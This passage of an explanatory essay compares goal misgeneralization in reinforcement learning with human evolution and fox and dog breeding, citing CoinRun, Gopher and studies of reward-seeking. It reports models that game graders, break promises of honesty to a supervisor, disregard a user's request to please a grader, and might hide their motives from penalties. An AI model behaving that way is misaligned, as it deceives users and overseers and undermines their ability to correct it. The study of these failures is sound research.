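The best-known test of goals that score equally in training is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent had to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward was 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally still ran to the right-hand end.

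An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the gap was small because training had probably taught the agent to avoid monsters and lava, not to look for coins.

"Go to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going. Its critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had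 therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same training.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference must have come from the network and its learning method. The bias towards simple solutions may explain some preferences like this.

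In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of those levels, as the baseline did in the rerun, it loses the reward in only 0.9% of its training episodes, so even that small a difference in reward was enough to change the agents' behavior.

A second maze experiment was less encouraging. The agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. The experimenters then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because an agent that heads for the corner and then looks around loses very little reward. Variety in training helps only if it makes an agent with the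 wrong goal lose a substantial amount of reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the problem without assuming that a system has a goal inside it. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance. In one experiment, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it but earned no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

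The short episodes did contain evidence about what was valuable, because only apples earned points. But an agent that overvalued shields lost almost no points within 25 steps. Training with 100-step episodes, which were long enough for the agent to encounter situations without monsters, removed the problem.

Shah and colleagues found a similar error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that was trained without RL. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers. In each example, the computer asked the user for both unknowns before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to always ask at least one question, a rule that fitted all ten examples.

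Such experiments show that misgeneralization happens but not how often. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their cases to produce it, so the cases are poor evidence about its frequency in practice.

### Goals that disagree once in 10,000 cases

Two goals usually lead to different behaviour in some training cases, if only a few. Suppose they do so in 1 case out of 10,000, and there one goal leads to success and the other to complete failure.

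In natural selection, drift swamps any advantage smaller than about 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. For a population of 10,000, that is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one extra offspring in 20,000. The limit is gradual. According to a standard formula that Kimura derived, a single new copy of a variant with advantage s takes over the population with probability

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Nₑs)).

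A variant with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over. An advantage of 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes a variant 2.3 times as likely to take over as one with no effect. A tenth of that advantage makes it only 1.1 times as likely, and ten times the advantage makes it 20 times as likely.

If a rare situation arises in 1 life out of 10,000, and a variant lets its carrier have a normal number of offspring in that situation instead of none, the variant's advantage is 10⁻⁴, just above the limit. It is about four times as likely to spread as a variant with no effect, but it would still have to arise about 5,000 times, on average, before one copy took over. If the variant prevented the loss of only a tenth of the carrier's offspring in that situation, its advantage would be 10⁻⁵, and drift would mostly decide whether it spread.

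In RL, the corresponding limit comes from noise in the rewards. If single rewards have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n episodes has a random error of about σ/√n, so detecting a difference of δ takes roughly (σ/δ)² episodes. For a model that passes half the time, σ is 0.5, and detecting a difference of 10⁻⁴ takes about 25 million episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 5.3 million. The goals would have disagreed in about 530 of those, but chance alone would typically change the total number of passes by about 1,150.

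Noise falls as a model improves. At a pass rate of 99%, σ is about 0.1, and a million episodes are enough. The table gives the smallest difference each process could register over a whole run. The pretraining figure assumes that the loss varies by about 3 bits from token to token.

| Process | Samples | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Effective population of 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the average number of offspring |
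| RL at a 50% pass rate | 5.3 million episodes | 2 × 10⁻⁴ of an episode's reward |
| RL at a 99% pass rate | 5.3 million episodes | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of an episode's reward |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token |

Human evolution and a large RL run have surprisingly similar limits on the smallest differences they can select for. Backpropagation does not help RL here, because the noise is in the reward and not in the derivatives. Both limits come from averaging over a finite number of noisy samples. Over roughly 2Nₑ generations, drift replaces all 2Nₑ copies of a gene with descendants of a single copy, so selection can average over about 4Nₑ² copies in that time. Detecting a difference δ against noise σ takes about (σ/δ)² samples. If chance makes the number of descendants per copy vary by about 1, this rule again gives a limit of 1/(2Nₑ).

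These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They assume that training averages evenly over the whole run, but a high learning rate gives more weight to recent episodes. GRPO also removes the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others, by comparing answers within a group.

Even when training registers a difference, it may not correct the goal. A large network has the capacity to learn an exception for the rare case and otherwise keep the goal it had.

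A developer, unlike natural selection, can make a rare situation common. If the situation in which the goals lead to different actions makes up 2% of episodes instead of 0.01%, the difference becomes visible after about 625 episodes. But the developer has to think of the situation first. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" always led to booking a restaurant. They point out that every training set has many conditions that never vary, from the absence of a world war to the availability of cheap clean water.

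### Unrewarded habits that spread anyway

The thresholds apply to strategies that a model already tries. Recent experiments on language models suggest that whether the model tries the better strategy often enough can also decide the outcome, even when the difference in score is large.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, follow habits through RL with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. If a trait is a fixed property of an answer, such as agreeing with the user, its average level T changes in one training step by

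ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, ω is the factor by which the step multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose half of all answers agree with the user, and a training step makes these 2% more likely and the others 2% less likely. The covariance is 0.01, so agreement rises from 50% to 51%. The equation applies whatever the reason for the 2% changes, so a trait can spread just because good answers tend to have it.

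Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each problem came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 1,600 problems with eight answers to each. Afterwards, they gave the model wrong hints to see whether its answers followed them.

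| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The reward was correct, so relying on hints was a misgeneralized habit and not the result of a wrong score. Models trained without hints learned to get 99% of the problems right, so a model that relies on hints with 75% accuracy misses out on about a quarter of its possible reward. By the (σ/δ)² rule, a gap that size shows up within a handful of episodes, yet two of the three runs ended with the model still relying on hints.

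The way the method compares answers may explain this. With four options, following a hint that is right 75% of the time immediately beats guessing, while learning arithmetic takes longer. Once all eight answers to a problem follow the hint, they all earn the same reward, so comparing them creates no pressure to change. There were only three runs per setting, and the model was tiny, so a larger model might stop following the hint more easily.

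Soubki and colleagues stress that the Price equation accounts for past changes and does not forecast future ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast. It combines the advantage the reward gives a behaviour with how common that behaviour is after the model has learned from example answers and before RL starts. The resulting replicator equation, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Other developers had reported that most safety-relevant behaviours are already in place before RL. The Beam report also finds this starting point informative, but it finds that RL can dramatically change how common the behaviours are.

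### When the score itself is wrong

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how well the agent scores on the training reward. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly when the situation changes, as when it runs past the coin, while an agent that follows a wrong reward scores well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent of the second kind, a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

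It can be hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it misgeneralized its goal or was trained on a wrong score. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of these answers were inconsistent. If the model misgeneralized its goal, the remedy is to include more harmful requests in training. But if the ratings were wrong, more training on them would make the model worse, so they would need to be changed first.

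Geodesic's toy model shows how selection pressure brings out a flaw. An honest strategy solves 80% of the tasks, and a hack earns the reward every time. If both are equally common at the start, the model learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to work honestly, but switches to the hack with enough training.

How long the switch takes depends on how a process treats rare strategies. Under the replicator equation, a hack grows at the same relative rate however rare it is, so one that starts at 1 attempt in a million takes only three times as long to become as common as honest work as one that starts at 1 in 100. Under Geodesic's policy gradient, the update shrinks as the strategy's probability falls, so the rarer hack takes about 10,000 times as long. In that case, suppressing a hack before RL begins offers real but temporary protection. The Beam report's success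 with a replicator equation is a reason not to count on the factor of 10,000.

The detection limits also apply to flaws in a score. If a grader wrongly passes confident nonsense in 1 case out of 10,000, a run of 5 million episodes will probably not exploit the error, but a run of 50 million may. The safety of adding episodes therefore depends on the grader's accuracy.

Both failures can occur together when one process selects a reward and another learns from it, as with the sugar receptor and the child. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested this with agents that had simulated needs, such as hunger, and earned reward for relieving them. An evolutionary search adjusted twelve parameters of the reward so that agents learning from it would do best at the designer's task. The experimenters then added a free action that reset the agent's needs. Learning collapsed, and the agent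 did worse than one rewarded for the task alone. The selected reward had misgeneralized because the search had never included the shortcut, but the agent was still following that reward faithfully.

### Models that aim at the grader

A language model can know that it is being graded and try to work out what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking means acting to score well with whatever grades the system, which is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat hacked its reward without knowing what a reward was. Conversely, a model can seek reward and still behave as intended. For example, it might consider rigging the tests that check its code, but solve the problem properly because it expects a grader to notice.

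When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a competent reward-seeker and a model that wants to help earn the same score. Training may then produce reward-seeking as a misgeneralized goal, with effects that appear only when the grader is absent or the model believes it is. Where a flawed grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, the reward-seeker scores higher.

Researchers had argued for years about whether RL would produce a model that cares about reward. Some held that RL should eventually favor the goal of earning reward over the goal of completing the task, because real rewards never match the task exactly. Others replied that RL strengthens whatever thinking preceded a reward. An agent that solves a maze has to represent exits and walls, but it need not represent the reward. On this view, a model's high reward alone is no reason to expect that it cares about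 reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the motives. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model's beliefs about the grader were influencing what it did. The team used training documents instead of the prompt to instil these beliefs because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test.

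They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that had no safety training. One task made the model choose between finishing a piece of work and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
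| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared in 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about harmless matters such as quotation mark style. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Their choices changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, so it is unlikely that the later models were simply more responsive to documents in general.

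Some models also wrote out their reasoning. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model found that the grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the request. Højmark and colleagues chose such examples by hand, but on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in about 30% of transcripts.

In a separate experiment, the team compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with versions trained to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained versions. Rewarding a model for exploiting one set of flaws apparently made it more responsive to graders in general.

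The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This was a course project on a single model, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 result holds for RL in general.

### Two effects of varied training

The usual remedy for misgeneralization is more varied training. This worked in CoinRun, but Højmark and colleagues argue that it may fail against reward-seeking. An agent that only runs to the right scores badly in a new training environment, which reveals the problem, whereas a reward-seeker works out what the new grader rewards and scores well.

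Variety might even make reward-seeking more likely, according to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model to work out when RL should favour reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows how adding environments could favor reward-seeking over local habits. Suppose that in each environment a tenth of the successful attempts come from a habit that works only there, such as always checking one particular file, and a thousandth come from reward-seeking. Suppose also, as in Geodesic's model, that a strategy takes off after a number of episodes inversely proportional to its starting share. Every episode can strengthen reward-seeking, but only episodes in a habit's own environment can strengthen that habit. With 10 environments, each habit gets a tenth of the episodes and still takes off ten times sooner than reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, each habit gets a thousandth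 of the episodes, and reward-seeking takes off ten times sooner. The two would take off at the same time with 100 environments, or with 1,000 if reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start.

Similarly, in the essay's own toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more diverse training has to be before it dominates. The boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. By the same arithmetic, diverse training would also favour any other strategy that works everywhere, including a sincere wish to do what the user asks. If that wish is more common than reward-seeking before RL starts, and the graders are accurate, diverse training should strengthen it instead.

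Measurements could help settle which strategies a given training run favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Training directly against the bad behaviour may not remove reward-seeking either. If the developer penalises a reward-seeking model for cheating, the model may learn only that this grader penalises cheating. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer has an unwanted trait. That could work for hint-following, which is visible in the answers. A penalty for reward-seeking would require detecting the motive behind an answer, which a reward-seeking model would have a reason to hide.

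## How far humans and bred animals depart from what they were selected for

Most people want children, but few have as many as they could raise, and almost nobody sets out to spread their genes. Whether humans seem close to what natural selection favoured or very far from it therefore depends on what counts as the target. Selective breeding gives a cleaner comparison, because the breeder chooses the target. A Siberian team bred foxes for friendliness, and the foxes became very friendly within a few decades. This comparison is limited, however, because no breeder has yet had to control an animal smarter than people.

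### Two children instead of ten

At 2024 rates, women would have an average of 2.2 births each, down from about 5 in the 1960s, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Fertility is below that level in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which have 68% of the world's people, according to *Did you know?*, a note in the demography magazine N-IUSSP based on the same data. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the average is below one.

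The UN expects the global fertility rate to reach 2.1 births per woman in 2050. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that it has probably fallen below the replacement level already. According to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they put the worldwide replacement level nearer 2.20 because more children die in poor countries. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

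Human goals are often said to differ greatly from fitness. Contraception removes the main way sex raises fitness, yet people want sex as much as before, and a man who has a vasectomy does not lose interest in it. Seeking status is also less closely tied to reproduction than it was. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi found in 2016 that higher-status men in 33 non-industrial societies tended to have more children, though the correlation was only about 0.19. Today a man can put the same effort into raising his chess rating, which may not lead to more children.

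Low fertility is weaker evidence that humans have departed from what they were selected for than it looks, because natural selection depends on relative numbers. Where the average is 1.4 children per woman, a woman with two is increasing her genes' share of the population. A better measure compares how many descendants people leave with how many they could leave. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected contraception, averaged about ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century. Few couples in rich countries have close to ten, though most could feed that many.

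Having a small family can help each child do better without increasing the parents' fitness. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports a trade-off between how many children parents have and how much they invest in each. Anna Goodman and colleagues followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, together with all their descendants, and found that people from smaller families were better educated and richer, but that small families led to fewer descendants in the long run.

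By donating sperm, a man could spend a few hours and have a dozen more children whom other people would feed and educate. If men cared mainly about spreading their genes, they would pay clinics to accept them as donors, but clinics often have to pay the donors.

### People who want children

One argument that humans have departed little from what they were selected for is that most people say they want children. The UN Population Fund surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries, and most thought two or three children ideal, according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted. UN News' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025) attributes the shortfall to living costs, gender inequality and uncertainty about the future. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan, only about 22% had no children and did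 not want any.

The desire for children is common and separate from the desire for sex, but it is limited. If everyone in the UN survey had the number of children they considered ideal, the average would rise to between two and three, still far below ten.

People limited the size of their families long before the contraceptive pill. Infanticide was common in some foraging societies, where parents had to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work from a young age, had larger families. One interpretation is that natural selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing children against other things according to circumstances, rather than a single wish for offspring that modern technology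 then disrupted. Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making people more like foragers again, in which case today's small families would be an old response to conditions people have faced before.

This account explains why people stop at two children, but their behavior still differs from what would maximize their fitness. A forager who cannot carry two infants may raise more survivors by having fewer babies, whereas a prosperous couple who stop at two for the sake of their careers will, judging by the Swedish data, have fewer descendants. People may be weighing the same things in the same way their ancestors did, but the effect on fitness has changed.

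### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) rejects comparisons with individual motives and instead measures a species' success by something like the number of copies of its genes. By that measure, he puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. This is about right if the score is a head count, since there are 8.3 billion people, according to INED's *All countries*, and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

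Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly turned animals away from reproduction, we should find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped breeding. Nobody has found such traces, for example the ruins of a dinosaur city. He accepts that humans would not be here if their own line had failed this way, which weakens the evidence from their survival. He also thinks individuals who do not care about fitness are irrelevant, because evolution works by trying out many imperfect individuals at once.

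Commenters on the essay reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even at the expense of the species, rather than large populations. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The tall plants take over, but a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit and fewer seeds than the original bushes did, so by Cannell's measure selection has failed.

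Cannell answers that species compete as well as genes, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. But someone who picks the measure after seeing the outcome can make any process look successful. For example, cattle exceed humans in total body mass, as one commenter points out, but that is because people breed them for food, and it doesn't suggest that cattle want to multiply.

Human history so far also fits several measures of evolutionary success that could later diverge, such as the number of copies of DNA molecules and the number of copies of the same information in any form. If people one day move their minds to computers and abandon DNA, they will score zero on the first measure and perhaps very well on the second. Cannell rightly objects that this future cannot count as evidence because it has not happened, but past population growth also cannot show what people would do if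 they had the option.

His argument does show that a species can pursue many things other than fitness for tens of thousands of years and still multiply enormously. Much of human population growth came from medicine and farming, which people developed because they disliked illness and hunger. For most of that time, acting on these motives also helped spread human genes.

### Whether selection will close the gap

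Natural selection continues, so it might eventually correct low fertility. People who want large families have more children, and if the children inherit the wish, it spreads. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) applied this reasoning to population forecasts. It assumed that fertility has a heritability of 0.3, meaning that inheritance accounts for 30% of the variation in the number of children. According to the summary in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, this assumption makes projected world fertility start to rise again around 2060 and reach 2.21 children per woman in 2100, instead of 1.82.

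Family size runs in families, but only weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that people over 40 had about 4% more children for each additional sibling. Where the average is two children, that is 0.08 of a child. A common rule estimates heritability by doubling the correlation between parents and children. If family size varies equally in both generations, that correlation is about 0.08 and the estimate is about 0.16, roughly half of what Collins and Page assumed. Genes alone may account for even less, since children also get their religion and their idea of a normal family from their parents. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* suggests that any genetic influence probably acts more through an inclination to have children than through the ability to conceive.

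The Icelandic study gives some support to the idea that selection has more heritable variation to act on when families are small. Its heritability estimates were higher in decades when people had fewer children. However, the estimates use the doubling rule, so they may reflect culture as well as genes.

*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* disputes the forecast of a rebound on two grounds. Fertility is falling even in groups with large families, and some of those groups are already below replacement. High fertility is also inherited imperfectly. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have an average of three children each, of whom 1.5 are daughters. If only 60% of the daughters also have large families, each woman leaves an average of 0.9 daughters who do, and the group shrinks unless enough women from small families join it. If 80% do, the average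 is 1.2 and the group grows by a fifth per generation.

Whichever forecast is right, heritable fertility is weak evidence of how closely people's present goals match fitness. It means that some people's inherited inclinations lead them to have more children than others, so selection can act on those differences. Collins and Page forecast that about three generations of selection would add only 0.39 children per woman. Technology can change the effects of human desires much faster than that.

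### Whether fitness is a target at all

Kaj Sotala made a more basic objection in a 2023 essay, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. If so, nobody can be "misaligned with fitness". *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, responds to this essay and others.

In Sotala's example, you keep 100 moths and prefer pale ones. You let all of the palest moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. This raises the share of the gene variant for paleness from 60% to 67.5%. The variant has higher fitness than the other variant only because you preferred pale moths.

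The traits that natural selection favours change with the environment. English peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot blackened the trees, and then dark moths escaped birds more often. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became the majority again. Sotala concludes that we should compare people with the specific traits that selection favoured in their ancestors, such as caring for children, enjoying sex and feeling jealous, all of which people still have.

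One reply is that selection in the wild is better described as favouring reproduction than as favouring any one colour. Soot and birds affect which colour helps moths survive to breed, and that colour spreads. A breeder, by contrast, can choose a colour on a whim, and that choice then determines which moths reproduce.

A second problem is that Sotala's test is almost impossible to fail. People have two eyes and care for their children because selection favoured both traits. If the target is whatever traits selection left behind, every species matches its target by definition. Comparing what a trait did for ancestors with what it does now is more informative.

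In later discussion, Sotala accepted a weaker form of the evolution argument, that drives can persist after their effects have changed. He rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable compared with what selection favoured. An ancient forager who heard how doctors eradicated smallpox would understand hating disease, even without understanding vaccines. This is a fair correction to the stronger claim about how much people have changed, but it does not narrow the gap between how many descendants people have and how many they could have.

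The baseline therefore depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | What people do | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The species survives and multiplies | 8.3 billion people are alive | None so far |
| People want and raise children | Most do | Small |
| People leave as many descendants as they can | They average about two children where ten are possible | Large |
| People value the spread of their genes for its own sake | Hardly anyone does | Nearly total |

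The third row is closest to what natural selection selects for, while the fourth is about motives. Cannell's case rests on the first row and Sotala's mostly on the second, so neither argument refutes a claim based on the third or fourth. Anyone who claims that AI systems will do better or worse than humans needs to specify which row they mean.

### Foxes bred for friendliness

When people breed animals, they choose which behaviour to select for. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment of this kind in Siberia in 1959, with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in American Scientist in 1999. Starting when each pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team graded the foxes when they were seven or eight months old. Foxes in the lowest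 class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. Typically, no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females were allowed to breed. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that learning would not explain the results.

By the sixth generation, the team had to add a new top class for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. These "elite" foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The team swapped newborns and embryos between friendly and unfriendly mothers, which confirmed that much of the difference was genetic.

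Trut estimated that 35% of the variation in the foxes' response to people was genetic. Given that figure, the breeding rule amounts to about 0.8 bits of selection per parent on the measure that Hledík and colleagues use, compared with about 0.07 bits for all heritable differences in fitness in a typical wild population. The foxes thus underwent more than ten times as much selection per generation, all of it on one trait.

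Belyaev's foxes also developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which his team saw as side effects of selection for tameness. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding stock to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes already had white patches and were comfortable with people. The experiment therefore did not start with wild animals, and the changes in appearance are doubtful evidence that selection for behaviour has unexpected physical effects. The behavioural result still holds, because unselected farm foxes did not become nearly as friendly as the selected line.

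It is less clear what the foxes came to want. Much of the change seems to involve fear. Farm-bred pups normally begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the selected pups did not until nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' resting level of stress hormones was just over half that of unselected foxes. A fox can enjoy people's company without caring whether they are well, and Belyaev's test could not distinguish between enjoying their company and caring about them.

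### What dogs were bred to do

Dogs have lived with people for more than ten thousand years, and most are friendly to them. In a Japanese experiment, dogs that gazed longer at their owners had a larger rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, but hand-raised wolves did not. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and many of the exceptions were bred for fighting or guarding.

Herding dogs show how a breeder can get the right behaviour from a motive that differs from the breeder's own. Shepherds want their sheep in the pen, and for generations they bred from the dogs that were best at getting them there. This produced dogs that love to stalk and circle moving things, which is part of a wolf's hunting behaviour without the kill. That motive serves the shepherd's goal on a hill farm, but in a suburb it may lead a border collie to try to herd children, cyclists and cars.

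Modern breeders have often selected for looks rather than behaviour. They gave pugs and bulldogs flat faces and, unintentionally, breathing problems. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues reported in 2022, from a survey of more than 18,000 dogs, that breed explains only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. This would be expected if breeders selected mostly for appearance. Dog breeds are therefore limited evidence of how well selection for behaviour works, and the foxes are a better test.

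### Breeding people to be friendly

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) argues that natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour.

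Christiano also considers breeding people with much greater abilities. He imagines the smartest of the currently friendly humans running the breeding programme carefully as each generation becomes more capable. He thinks it could plausibly still fail at some point, but only very far beyond current human abilities. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records a similar view that people could, with some effort, breed animals that are somewhat smarter than humans and still friendly and docile.

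These are judgements about experiments that nobody has run. The fox results make the first part more believable, since a few decades of selection produced a large change in a social trait. Friendliness would be harder to judge in humans because a person, unlike a fox, could work out that whoever brings the food is choosing which of them will breed, and might act friendly for as long as the breeder was watching.

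One objection to Christiano is based on the tiger's coat, which is bright orange but works as camouflage because deer have trouble telling orange from green. Selection for hiding from deer left the tiger conspicuous in a way that deer could not detect. Breeders may likewise leave a dangerous trait in place because none of their tests detect it. This risk is limited with dogs and foxes because their range of behaviour is known at the start, and a few dozen generations do not take them far from it.

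The tiger example shows that a flaw can go undetected, but not how often this happens. Given the bias towards simple solutions, most animals that pass a breeder's tests may be sincerely friendly if that is the simplest way for a brain to pass. In foxes, the simplest way may have been to become less fearful, which is enough to make a fox suitable as a pet.

Such a difference could matter if the animals became more capable. If dogs became far more intelligent than people but kept their present affections, they might look after their owners devotedly. Or they might decide that the ideal owner throws balls all day and never goes to work, and then alter or replace the owners they have. Because dogs can't change their owners in this way today, both kinds of dog would currently behave the same.

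Christiano's programme partly addresses this problem because its breeders grow more capable along with the people they breed and can devise harder tests. But the programme would also have produced those breeders, so if an early test had favoured people who avoid open conflict over people who wish others well, later breeders might share the flaw and see nothing wrong with it. Animal breeders have never faced this difficulty, because foxes and dogs remained less capable than the people selecting them, and owners could lock up a dangerous dog or stop breeding from it.

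## Whether AI goals should misgeneralize less or more than human ones

In situations covered by training and testing, AI goals should stay closer to what developers intended than human goals stayed to genetic fitness, because developers can find and correct far more problems than natural selection could eliminate. There is much less reason to expect this in situations that nobody can test in advance, where some differences between the two processes make a mismatch more likely.

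Human goals also diverge so far from genetic fitness that a model could stay much closer to its training target and still be unsafe to put in charge of anything important.

### Correcting one habit at a time

Humans on the savannah had no ice cream, so natural selection could not act against the taste for it. Pope's *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* contrasts this with AI training, in which developers can penalise a model for specific behaviours they don't want.

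Natural selection could act on the taste now, but slowly. A variant that dulled it and gave its carriers 1% more offspring would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. By contrast, a developer who catches a chatbot praising bad business plans can collect examples of frank answers and use them in the next training run. Backpropagation then computes the slope of the loss for every parameter that contributes to the praise. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* predicts that gradient descent would remove unwanted behaviour more efficiently than a breeder could.

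The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* contrasts evolution's sparse supervision with the dense supervision in AI training. Evolution selects only for gene variants that spread, so any odd set of drives that spread them would do. Developers can specify billions of the answers they want, which rules out many odd solutions. They can also grade an answer in minutes, while counting someone's grandchildren takes decades.

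The pessimist in the dialogue replies that such training selects for whatever seems good to the graders. The chatbot might become frank about business plans but keep praising bad poems, or it might learn subtler praise that graders miss. Selecting precisely on a score can also have side effects. In one of the pessimist's examples, a breeder who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop gets bullies that make their neighbours lay less.

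A developer who thinks of poems can also test for that. Direct correction is therefore a large advantage for any habit that shows up in training in a form the grader recognises, but not for one that never shows up there, because changing the habit slightly then doesn't change the score.

### Concepts before goals

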